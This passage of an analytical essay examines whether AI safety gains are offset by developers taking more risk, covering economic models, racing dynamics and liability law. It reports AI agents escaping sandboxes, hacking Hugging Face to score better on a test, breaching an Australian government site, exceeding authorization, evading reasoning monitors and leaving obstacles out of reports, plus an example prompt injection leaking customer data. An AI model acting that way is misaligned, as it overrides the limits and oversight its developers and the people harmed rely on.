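So far the developer can always gain more by adding capability. In practice there is a limit at any given time, because a bigger system costs more to build and customers have only so much use for it. Suppose C can't usefully go above 3. With k = 1, the developer reaches this limit when S is 4, and further safety work can't lead it to add more capability.

| Safety work S | Capability C | Survival | Developer's expected utility (k = 1) | Other person's expected utility (k = 10) |
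|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1.21 | 6.67 |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 1.89 | 6.14 |
| 6 | 3 | 61% | 2.43 | 7.88 |
| 8 | 3 | 69% | 2.75 | 8.93 |
| 12 | 3 | 78% | 3.12 | 10.12 |

Survival follows a U-shape as S increases. Raising S from 2 to 4 lowers survival, which doesn't return to its level at S = 2 until S reaches 6. The person with k = 10 prefers a world with the system to one without it only if S is above 11.

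Flying probably followed the same curve. Early safety improvements led many more people to fly, and once people were flying about as much as they wanted to, later improvements mostly reduced deaths. A pilot who flew as recklessly as possible today would save passengers only a few minutes, which wouldn't justify the added risk of a crash.

### Are AI developers holding back?

A developer can offset a safety gain only if worry about safety is holding it back. That is why the bill-paying agent's developer didn't offset at all when it paid for none of the harm. A developer's restraint is the gap between what it does and what it would do if safety were no concern. In 2024, an early reader of the model raised an objection related to the ceiling, which was that they saw little restraint among AI companies at the time.

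In the model, a developer that ignored safety would choose C = 3 whatever S was. Raising S from 2 to 4 would then lift the chance of survival from 22 to 47 percent. The reader thought that AI companies might go on like this until they succeeded or caused a disaster. The model's author largely agreed about 2024, but expected companies to show more restraint once systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks.

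Modeling Cooperation, which built a web app with Robert Trager to explore a related model, finds the same condition when several companies compete. A safety breakthrough always reduces risk if companies are already at their "performance boundary", where further performance is prohibitively expensive, but it may not if they are far from it. Companies offset more of the safety gain when they compete because they accept more risk to beat their rivals.

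Modeling Cooperation, however, thinks a safety improvement is very unlikely to raise total risk in practice, because that would require the improvement to work at every level of performance and the winner of the race to be determined by a particular formula. The single-developer model has no race, but it also assumes that safety work helps at every level. That assumption is doubtful for AI, where a method that controls one generation of systems may fail on the next.

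In August 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, another OpenAI model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused that training again.

OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its flagship model. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

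In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for companies to improve AI capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Anthropic then postponed pre-training, the first large stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

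Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying he might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, goes further and describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

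So the objection no longer holds in its 2024 form, because at least two developers say they are holding back for the sake of safety. But the restraint visible to outsiders is modest. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out nearly two months after the company scrapped 6.1. Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. Six weeks may be substantial in that race, but it is also the most time Anthropic could regain by dropping the delay after a safety breakthrough.

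Another comparison suggests that companies would hold back more if their rivals had to do the same. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (Diario TI, in Spanish) reports that the law Amodei proposes would impose an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, and that he presents Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. The legal wait would be four to six times as long as the voluntary one, but it would apply only to a much more capable model and would exempt safety work.

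People also disagree about what counts as holding back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi accepts that it sometimes does so, but argues that Anthropic is still racing toward superintelligence and leads others to race.

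Some of the restraint may be commercial rather than a response to the risk of catastrophe. Customers don't want a model that exceeds its instructions and reports badly on its own work, so a company that cared only about sales might have held back GPT-6.1 Astra too. If so, a safety gain that made catastrophe less likely would not have brought the release forward.

### Releases that followed new safeguards

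Evidence of offsetting itself has to come from cases in which a safeguard led a company to go further. The clearest is OpenAI's return to training after the September escape. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and cut off internet access. It resumed training on October 1, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. OpenAI gave the repairs as its reason for resuming.

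OpenAI paused training because the escape showed that its containment was weaker than it had thought, and it resumed once it judged the containment better. The model predicts both steps. Resuming the old plan with better containment would count as offsetting only if OpenAI then trained something riskier than it had planned, and its statements don't show whether it did. The repairs were also not certain to hold. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said its testing found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which is a weaker claim than that no route existed.

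OpenAI's November release of GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to interpret. OpenAI said the model had its "strongest safeguards yet", but it was also the first model the company had released publicly that met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes both statements from OpenAI's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model.

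Better safeguards therefore came with a more dangerous capability, as one would expect if the company were offsetting a safety gain by taking more risk. On most tests of alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

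But OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, opens with better results at lower cost and doesn't cite the safeguards as the reason for the release. A company under commercial pressure might have released the model even with weaker safeguards, in which case none of the safety gain from the stronger ones was offset.

Anthropic's November releases come closer to showing how a safeguard can let a developer deploy a model more widely. Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026), an article in Portuguese, explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable, the public version, has classifiers (programs that screen requests) that block dangerous cybersecurity and biology requests, while Mythos runs without some of them. If Anthropic would not have released the model publicly without classifiers, the classifiers let it reach far more people.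 The wider release could still be worthwhile, because the public version is harder to misuse.

Customers can also offset a safety gain. OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. According to the company's September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without the safeguards it has in normal use, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Citing such improvements, the company told customers they could "delegate tasks with greater confidence". If customers delegate more tasks or riskier ones, they offset some of the gain. The size of the gain is uncertain because OpenAI built the test itself, and weeks later the company withheld the next version for straying beyond its authorization.

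None of these cases shows how much of a safety gain a developer offset. To measure that, we would need to know how far the safeguard reduced risk at a fixed scale and what the company would have released without it, and neither is in the public record. The record also contains more pauses after bad news than expansions after good news, and a company that stops quickly after an alarm may still be slow to expand after a breakthrough.

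Companies could estimate their own offsetting by writing down, before testing a safeguard, what they would release if it worked and what they would release if it failed. An outside evaluator could later compare the two plans. Companies' internal rules would also help estimate offsetting. A company that releases any model whose estimated risk is below a fixed limit will tend to offset all of a safety gain, because each improvement allows it to release a more capable model without exceeding the limit.

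### Does safety work only postpone the disaster?

Some philosophers think safety work can backfire even if developers don't respond to it. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, ask us to imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't save her, so it is kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones now. They apply the same reasoning to AI in four premises:

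- A safety failure will happen. By a failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
- Safety measures raise the power that we expect AI to have at its first failure.
- We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present as a puzzle an argument that looks sound but leads to a conclusion few people will accept, that we shouldn't make AI safer. They don't extend it to precautions like sterilizing surgical instruments, because a clean scalpel doesn't grow more dangerous over time.

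The first premise assumes more than it seems to. If AI has a 10 percent chance of failing each year, it will eventually fail, after ten years on average. But if safety work halves that chance every year, to 5 percent, then 2.5 percent and so on, there is about an 81 percent chance that it never fails.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety could keep improving like this. Safety depends on fallible people and devices, and each step toward perfection is harder than the last, whereas causing damage takes no precision. Even if AI helped with safety as fast as it became more dangerous, the balance would fluctuate, and one bad period could be enough to cause a failure. These are good reasons to expect that some risk will always remain, but it could be small. If the risk stayed at 1 percent a year, failure would still be certain eventually, but it would take 100 years on average.

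That wait has value, which casts doubt on the second premise. Suppose each year of AI before the failure brings a benefit of 3, and the failure costs 2 for each year that AI has been growing. A failure after five years leaves the world 5 better off, and one after ten years leaves it 10 better off, so safety work that doubles the wait is worth having.

If the yearly benefit is only 1, the same delay turns a loss of 5 into a loss of 10, as the argument predicts. But then the best response is to stop building AI, just as the climber's best option is to come down. Withholding safety work makes sense only if stopping is impossible. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the benefits are too speculative to rely on, since an AI that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus. But the second premise requires the harm to be larger, and uncertainty about the benefits doesn't show that it is.

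The premise also fails for a harm that can't get any worse. A fall from 500 feet is no deadlier than one from 300. Similarly, an AI that kills everyone in ten years does little more damage than one that kills everyone in five, and people get five more years of life. Cappelen and colleagues concede in a footnote that if damage has a maximum, the argument works only up to the height at which a fall could be fatal. They suggest that the damage from AI may have no maximum, because AI could torture people as well as kill them. Without that possibility, the argument applies better to large accidents than to extinction.

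The argument also assumes that safety work only delays failures, but some safety work produces small failures on purpose. OpenAI's agents found real ways out of their restricted environments, and the company closed these escape routes without any deaths. Cappelen and colleagues discuss learning from failure, but answer that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every climb worse. This overlooks that lessons from one climb can help with the next.

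Another response is to reduce the damage a failure does, as a net does for a falling climber. Cappelen and colleagues accept that ordinary measures of this kind can be worthwhile, but warn that they may make the timing of failures less predictable. If damage grows with the square of time, a failure that is certain to come in year 5 does 25 units of damage, while one that is equally likely in year 1 or year 9 does 41 on average. The comparison reverses if damage can't exceed 36, because the average for the unpredictable failure then drops to 18.5.

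People who think catastrophe is coming whatever we do might still want to prevent smaller disasters on the way. Cappelen and colleagues' best reply is that if AI seems safe, it will attract more funding, progress will speed up and the catastrophe will come sooner. This is offsetting by speed, so the strength of the reply depends on how much progress speeds up. If catastrophe is ten years away and safety work makes progress 10 percent faster, it arrives about 11 months earlier. Whether the safety work was still worth doing would depend on how many people the smaller disasters would have killed.

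## Would a developer that paid for all harm still take too much risk?

A developer that pays for all the harm it causes (φ = 1) chooses the efficient scale only if it also judges its risks correctly, gains nothing merely from beating a rival, and collects all the benefits it creates. AI developers probably fail all three conditions. Optimism about risk and the prize for beating a rival lead a developer to take too much risk, while benefits that other people get for free lead it to take too little risk.

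### Paying for harm you did not expect

A developer pays liability only after harm occurs, so it has to choose its scale based on the harm it expects. Suppose the developer of the bill-paying agent pays for all harm but expects only half the harm that will occur. It then chooses the same scale as a developer that judges the risk correctly and pays for half. A safety improvement that lowers the real harm from $20 to $16 per customer therefore backfires, as it did for the developer that paid for half.

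This developer, by contrast, bears the whole loss itself. After the safety gain it expects $16 million of claims a year and gets $32 million, so it should discover its mistake within a year or so. It would have no such chance to correct a mistake about a catastrophe that can happen only once.

In the single-developer model of catastrophe, a developer offsets more when it overestimates outsiders' safety work. With safety work S = 4 and k = 1, a developer that judges the risk correctly sets capability C at 3, and the chance of survival is 47 percent. A developer that thinks outsiders have done twice as much safety work as they have sets C at 7, and the chance of survival is only 17 percent.

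How much of that is offsetting depends on what the developer believed before. If it has always doubled the true figure, it had already chosen C = 3 when S was 2, and survival was 22 percent. The new safety work lowers survival to 17 percent, a fall of just over a fifth. For the developer that judges correctly, survival falls by the same proportion, from 61 to 47 percent. A constant exaggeration therefore makes the system much more dangerous but doesn't change the proportional effect of safety work.

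Suppose a developer judged S correctly when it was 2, but thinks the new work has raised S to 8 when it has only raised it to 4. The developer raises C from 1 to 7, and survival drops from 61 to 17 percent. Overrating the improvement increases offsetting. Underrating it reduces offsetting, so if this developer thought S had risen only to 3, it would choose C = 2 and survival would stay at 61 percent.

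In *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree*, Franzoni (2021) calls an injurer "risk-optimistic" if it thinks harm is less likely than the victim does, and "precaution-optimistic" if it thinks precautions work better than the victim does. Under strict liability, the injurer adds precautions until one more dollar of them saves a dollar of expected damages, so its care level depends on how quickly it thinks care reduces risk. If a developer underestimates its risk by the same amount at every level of care, it still takes the right care, but it expands too far because it underestimates the expected damages from each use.

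Franzoni asks which liability rule the injurer and the victim would agree on, given what each believes about the risk, without assuming that either is right. For a new technology, the evidence may support several views, and he cites an estimate that self-driving cars would need to drive billions of miles to prove their safety. If the victim thinks harm is more likely than the injurer does, they would agree on strict liability with damages greater than the harm.

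Suppose a developer thinks its agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a customer's savings, while the customer thinks the chance is 1 in 100. If the developer promises another $1,000 in damages, it expects to pay $1 and the customer expects to receive $10, so both expect to gain if the customer pays $5 more for the agent. Higher damages also make an optimistic developer more careful. If it estimates the risk at half its true level, however much care it takes, damages of twice the harm would give it the right incentives.

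Franzoni finds that negligence is better than strict liability when the injurer is more worried about the risk than the victims are. Under negligence, the victims bear the remaining risk, and the court sets the standard of care by their view of it. This could apply to AI companies whose leaders warn about dangers that most of their customers dismiss. Making such a company pay for all harm might keep it from offering products that customers would gladly use at their own risk.

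Letting the parties' beliefs decide has a weakness, because both may favor a change only because they disagree, just as two people who disagree about a horse race will both agree to a bet that one of them will lose. Franzoni checks for this by asking whether the change would still be worthwhile for both sides if they shared some single belief. The move to negligence always passes this test, but raising damages above the harm can fail if it leads the injurer to spend too much on precautions. Agreement between a developer and its customers also does nothing for a stranger whom the developer's mistake endangers.

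### Making things less safe on purpose

People who misjudge their own risk can be better off when their surroundings become less safe. In *Beneficial safety decreases*, Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz (2010) prove this with a model of someone who chooses their probability p of harm. Taking more risk raises the chance of some advantage, such as getting home sooner. That chance is α√p, where α is higher in a safer environment. If the harm is as bad as the advantage is good, the best choice is p = α²/4.

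The person in the example badly underestimates her risk when she aims for around 12.5 percent. When α is 0.706, she aims for 12.5 percent and runs a risk of 25 percent. If the environment gets slightly worse and α falls to 0.688, she aims for 11.8 percent and runs 14 percent. Her expected utility rises from 0.103 to 0.117 because the extra danger leads her to aim for a level of risk that she underestimates much less.

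The economist Armen Alchian suggested fitting every steering wheel with a spear pointed at the driver's heart. Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz think their model makes sense of this suggestion. They also cite a Dutch experiment that removed road-edge lines to make drivers slow down, which apparently worked.

A developer that pays for all harm is in the same position as the driver in the model, because it bears the risk it misjudges. But the result holds only for α between about 0.688 and 0.706, and it depends on an error that grows sharply at one level of risk. To improve outcomes by making a system more dangerous, a regulator would have to know where the developer's judgment goes wrong. If it knew that, it could tell the developer instead, whereas road engineers change the road because they can't reason with every driver.

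### When speed takes a prize from rivals

A company that releases a new AI system first can win customers, investors and staff who would otherwise have gone to a competitor. Part of its gain is the competitor's loss, so releasing early is worth more to the company than to society.

In the release-date version of the bill-paying example, bringing a release forward by q months is worth 12q − q² million dollars and causes r million dollars of harm per month, all of which the company pays for. Suppose the company has an identical competitor, and each month one gains on the other moves $4 million of expected profit from the slower to the faster. The company then brings its release forward until 16 − 2q = r, rather than stopping at 12 − 2q = r as it would without a competitor.

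| Harm per month, r ($ million) | Months early, no competitor | Welfare, no competitor ($ million) | Months early, racing | Welfare per company, racing ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −4 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 6 | 12 |

Both companies speed up equally, so neither gains on the other, and each releases one or two months too early. When a safety gain lowers r from 14 to 12, welfare falls from −$3 million to −$4 million. A safety gain can therefore reduce welfare even when developers pay for all harm. Once r is below 12, the race costs society $4 million per company but no longer affects the value of a safety gain.

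At r = 14 both companies lose $3 million and race anyway, because a company that dropped out would lose $4 million to its competitor. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. In its model, companies divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom". When there are more than a critical number of companies, they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains, in an account by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), that doom would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well "hope to be the one that wins".

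In the same model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts resources from safety to speed and raises the risk of doom. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few companies, it can also make development safer because each has enough for both speed and safety, but above a critical number of companies it raises the risk. Companies can also gain by credibly committing to go slowly, because their rivals then slow down too.

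*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models companies that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A company's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and a disaster costs every company something. When the companies are identical, cheaper computing power makes disaster more likely if the cost of safety rises quickly enough with performance. A large enough subsidy to just one company makes the chance of disaster arbitrarily small, because that company can win the race and still afford to be safe.

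They also let companies disagree about how expensive safety is. Subsidizing a company usually lowers the risk if it thinks safety is much more expensive than its rivals do, but often raises the risk if it thinks safety is only somewhat more expensive. They summarize an earlier model by Emery-Xu and others, in which making companies' capabilities public reduces risk unless the race is so rivalrous that cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

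These models don't settle what would happen at φ = 1. A company in them suffers its own loss from a disaster but doesn't pay for what everyone else loses, which gives it a reason to hurry besides beating its rivals. A shared disaster can also deter companies much less than a bill would. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect when each player deploys, because the same risk appears in every player's payoff. If a rival is about to deploy a system that might kill you, waiting doesn't protect you, so the danger gives you no reason to let the rival go first. A bill that went only to whoever caused the harm would affect the decision, provided that someone could collect it.

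Gan (2026) separates the two reasons in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The paper considers three companies developing AI from the point where it automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research, which raises the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy all three companies. A company that reaches the end point earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize.

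Each company judges whether another month of delay is worthwhile by how much it would reduce the hazard, the risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. Gan calculates the reduction each arrangement requires and the resulting risk.

| Arrangement | Cut in hazard required for a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race, each counting a third of the hazard it adds | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
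| Companies race, each counting all the hazard it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| No prize for speed, each counting a third of the hazard it adds | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| All companies follow one common pace | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

Counting all the hazard cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than half, but the prize alone keeps it more than five times as high as under a common pace. The 33 percent figure is probably too high for φ = 1, because Gan counts only the companies' own losses. A company that also had to pay for the public's losses would go more slowly.

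The numbers are illustrative. Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research. When Gan starts from 25 percent instead, counting all the hazard lowers the risk to about 8 percent, compared with 4 percent under a common pace, so the prize still matters, but much less.

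In Gan's model, companies also offset part of a safety improvement by moving faster. If safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent if speed did not change. But the companies raise capability research from 50 to 61 percent of their computing power, so the chance falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tries, the faster pace cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain. Companies on a common pace also raise their share of capability research after the same improvement, from 0.06 to 0.22 percent, but their response is efficient because they count everything they stand to lose.

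Offsetting could be more abrupt if companies hold back only as long as their rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that share a risk of disaster whenever their capabilities get ahead of a safety threshold, which rises at a steady rate. If this risk, the speed of safety progress and the companies' current income are all low, they can only end up racing. If all three are high, they can only end up pacing themselves. This suggests that faster safety progress would support pacing, while a lower risk from being ahead of the threshold could tip both companies into a race. Hiding new capabilities for a while before deploying them makes pacing harder to sustain.

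A little experimental evidence suggests that rivalry encourages risk-taking even when companies endanger only themselves. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two companies move along a track. A safe step advances a company by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5, and whoever is ahead when the game ends wins a prize. Each unsafe step raises a company's own chance of losing everything it has earned, but doesn't endanger the other company. In a race experiment with this kind of private risk, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led players to make unsafe choices. The analysis was exploratory and not preregistered, and the races were short. The finding fits the theory, but a company with lawyers and a board may not behave like a player in a game.

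### When benefits go to people who do not pay

Companies can also move too slowly, because the first to deploy shows its rivals what goes wrong without being compensated for that information. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can cause premature deployment when there is an advantage in being first, but that companies may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments.

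Suppose half the benefit of an earlier release goes to people who never pay the developer, such as competitors who learn from its design. The developer pays for all the harm, has no prize to win, and judges the risk correctly. It brings the release forward until half of 12 − 2q equals r. When r is 8, it doesn't bring the release forward at all, although two months would be efficient. When a safety gain lowers r to 4, it brings the release forward by two months, and welfare rises from 0 to $12 million.

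The value of offsetting is clearer with a further gain, from 4 to 2. If the developer kept its schedule unchanged, welfare would rise from $12 million to $16 million. Instead, the developer moves to four months and welfare rises to $24 million, close to the maximum of $25 million at five months.

In this example, the developer would choose the efficient date if it paid for half the harm, because its share of the costs would then match its share of the benefits. This is a reason to set φ below 1 when developers collect little of the good they do, but a poor one from the victims' point of view, since they would bear uncompensated harm for a benefit that may go to somebody else. Subsidizing the developer for the benefit it doesn't collect would correct its incentives just as well and leave victims fully compensated.

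Some of the unpaid benefits come from harms that the developer's product prevents. The legal scholar Ariel Porat argues in *Offsetting Risks* that tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, ignores these benefits. Porat uses "offsetting" to mean that one risk falls when another rises, which is different from risk compensation.

In Porat's example, an injurer must choose between two courses of action. One has a 10 percent chance of causing a harm of 5,000 and the other a 10 percent chance of causing a harm of 4,000, so their expected harms are 500 and 400. The injurer negligently chooses the first, adding 100 to the expected harm. If the accident happens, the court awards the full 5,000, so the injurer's expected liability is 500, five times the expected harm its negligence added.

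Porat would have courts credit the injurer for the risk it avoided, which would make the award 1,000 and the expected bill 100. Courts could instead subtract the 400 that the victim would have expected to lose anyway, but this would reduce the award only to 4,600 and the expected bill only to 460.

Porat is writing about negligence, but a similar gap exists under strict liability. If an AI system that reads medical scans causes $4 of harm per patient through missed tumors, and the doctors it replaces caused $10, a developer that pays for every missed tumor pays $4 per patient even though its system reduced harm by $6. If hospitals bear the cost of missed tumors, they will pay more for a safer system, and the higher price rewards the developer. If patients bear the cost and can't tell which hospital is safer, the developer may get nothing for the $10 of harm it prevents.

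Giving developers credit for the harm their systems prevent is difficult because somebody must decide what would have happened otherwise. Developers of medical systems would compare them with the worst doctor available to claim more credit. In a close race, the right comparison may be a rival's system that would have arrived a month later, in which case the credit should cover only one month of prevented harm.

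### Which effect is larger?

All these effects fit into one comparison. At the efficient release date, one more month is worth exactly r to society. Let a be the share of the benefit that the developer collects, b the share of the true harm that it expects, and s the profit that it would take from rivals by going a month earlier. The developer gains ar + s from the extra month and expects to pay br, so it goes too far if

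s > (b − a)r.

If the developer judges the risk correctly and collects the whole benefit, any prize makes it too hasty. If it collects half the benefit, only a prize larger than half the harm does. If it collects half the benefit and expects only half the harm, the two effects cancel, and any prize again makes it too hasty.

A safety gain lowers r but may leave the prize unchanged, so it can turn a developer that is too cautious into one that is too hasty. If a = 0.5, b = 1 and s = 3, the developer goes one month early when r is 8, although two months would be efficient. When r falls to 4, it goes five months early, although four would be efficient.

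For ordinary products, the benefits that developers don't collect probably matter most. Frequent claims soon correct a developer's estimate of harm, and it gains little by releasing an invoice tool a month before its competitors. A developer that paid for all harm might well be too cautious, and its offsetting would then be welcome.

For the most capable systems, a developer that paid for all harm would probably still take too much risk, though the evidence is weaker. OpenAI's September escape showed that the company had overestimated its containment, and it won't have damage claims to help it correct its estimate of a catastrophe that has never happened. The reward for being first also seems large. Amodei wants a law that would make every company wait several times longer than Anthropic waits voluntarily, which makes sense if a company that waits alone falls behind. However, Gan's model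 leaves out what customers gain from better AI, so the best pace for the companies could be too slow for everyone else. For example, if earlier AI would cure diseases, developers would receive only a small part of the benefit.

Some of these quantities could be measured better. Developers could publish the harm they expect before each release, and an insurer could compare it with the claims that follow. For catastrophes, the closest substitute is to check developers' predictions about near misses, such as how often an agent will escape its test environment. To learn about the prize, researchers could look for cases in which a developer moved its release date after a rival's announcement, although the risk had not changed. Investors' reactions would help to distinguish the prize from unpaid benefits. If an early release raises one company's value and lowers its rivals' by the same amount,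 it has mostly moved profit from them to that company. If the rivals' value rises too, they are probably learning from the release for free.

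## Which AI harms could developers be made to pay for?

The examples so far simply gave each developer a φ. For a real company, φ depends on what happens after its system harms someone. The developer pays the full cost only if the harm passes six tests:

- Someone notices it.
- Someone can trace it to the developer.
- The law recognizes it as something the developer must pay for.
- The court, or whoever negotiates the settlement, values it in full.
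- The developer has enough money to pay.
- There is a working court, and someone is able and willing to sue.

Any harm that fails a test stays with the victims, their insurers or the taxpayer. If 90 percent of the harm that reaches each test passes it, the developer pays 0.9⁶ of the total, so φ is about 0.53. At 80 percent, φ is only 0.26. In the bill-paying example, with φ at 0.53, a small safety gain lowers welfare when the agent does between about $15 and $23 of harm per customer.

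A court can make up for some harms that victims never claim for by awarding damages greater than the harm in the cases it does hear. If victims notice only half of an AI agent's mistakes, doubling the damages for the noticed ones makes the developer's expected payment equal to the full cost. But the court would have to know how many mistakes go unnoticed, and raising the damages achieves nothing if the developer already can't pay the original amount.

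### Noticing a harm and tracing it

On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails and texts that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. The company told Australia on September 10 by emailing an address for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

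Australia's security agencies had missed the break-in. According to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an inquiry would look into why. If OpenAI had not searched its records, probably nobody outside the company would have found out about it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to do so, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. That discretion affects the share of harm developers pay for, because a developer that pays only for the harm it finds can save money by not looking.

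The Australian government plans to make incident reporting compulsory and is expected to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties. These changes could raise φ even though they lower the penalty for each incident. If the share of incidents discovered rises from 20 to 80 percent, the expected penalty doubles even when the penalty for each incident is halved.

Victims who know they have been harmed may still struggle to prove who did it. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke out of a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were looking for data that would help them score better on the test, according to a court complaint described in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own, but it held the full record of what they had done.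 Hugging Face asked for this record that month, and OpenAI had not agreed to hand it over, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026).

Everyday failures can be harder to trace because several companies may be involved. Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to answer its email, and hidden instructions in a message cause the agent to send a customer's details to a thief. The shop, the company that built the email tool and the developer of the underlying model could each blame the others.

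### Which losses the law recognizes

Software makers have long been hard to sue in the United States. *How Should AI Liability Work?*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, explains that most injury law deals with physical harm, while software is intangible and courts have not settled what counts as careful software development. Customers also accept long contracts in which the developer disclaims all liability, though courts threw out similar disclaimers for physical products decades ago.

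Product liability can make a manufacturer pay without proof that it was careless, but for design flaws it now works much like negligence. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of the law, which judges often follow, courts weigh a design's risks against its usefulness, and the victim usually must show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. A developer with a reasonably safe assistant therefore pays no more in damages when it adds users. The rule is stricter for manufacturing flaws, such as one cracked bottle in a batch, but these will be rare in AI because all users of a model get the same one.

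US courts generally reject negligence claims for purely financial loss. If a bill-paying AI agent sends $5,000 to the wrong person, the customer's claim will usually depend on the contract, which the developer wrote.

Software's protection from liability has exceptions. After a fatal car crash, a federal appeals court let families sue Snap over the design of a filter that displayed the user's speed. California's AB 316 also bars companies from arguing that their AI caused the harm on its own to escape liability. They can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or did not cause it.

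The victim must still prove everything else the law requires. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in September 2026, partly under California's anti-hacking law. LASST alleges that the agents "knowingly" got in without permission, and that OpenAI's staff caused this knowingly or through willful blindness (Lotz 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). This will be harder to prove than it would be against a human hacker, because nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

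Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, makes a wider range of claims over ChatGPT, including negligence, strict liability, deception and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General also wants Altman to be personally liable. If courts accept the strict liability claim, developers could have to pay for harm from their chatbots even without proof of carelessness.

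The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they weren't careless. They can't exclude this liability by contract. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a victim to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the victim only has to show that this is likely, and the developer then has to disprove it.

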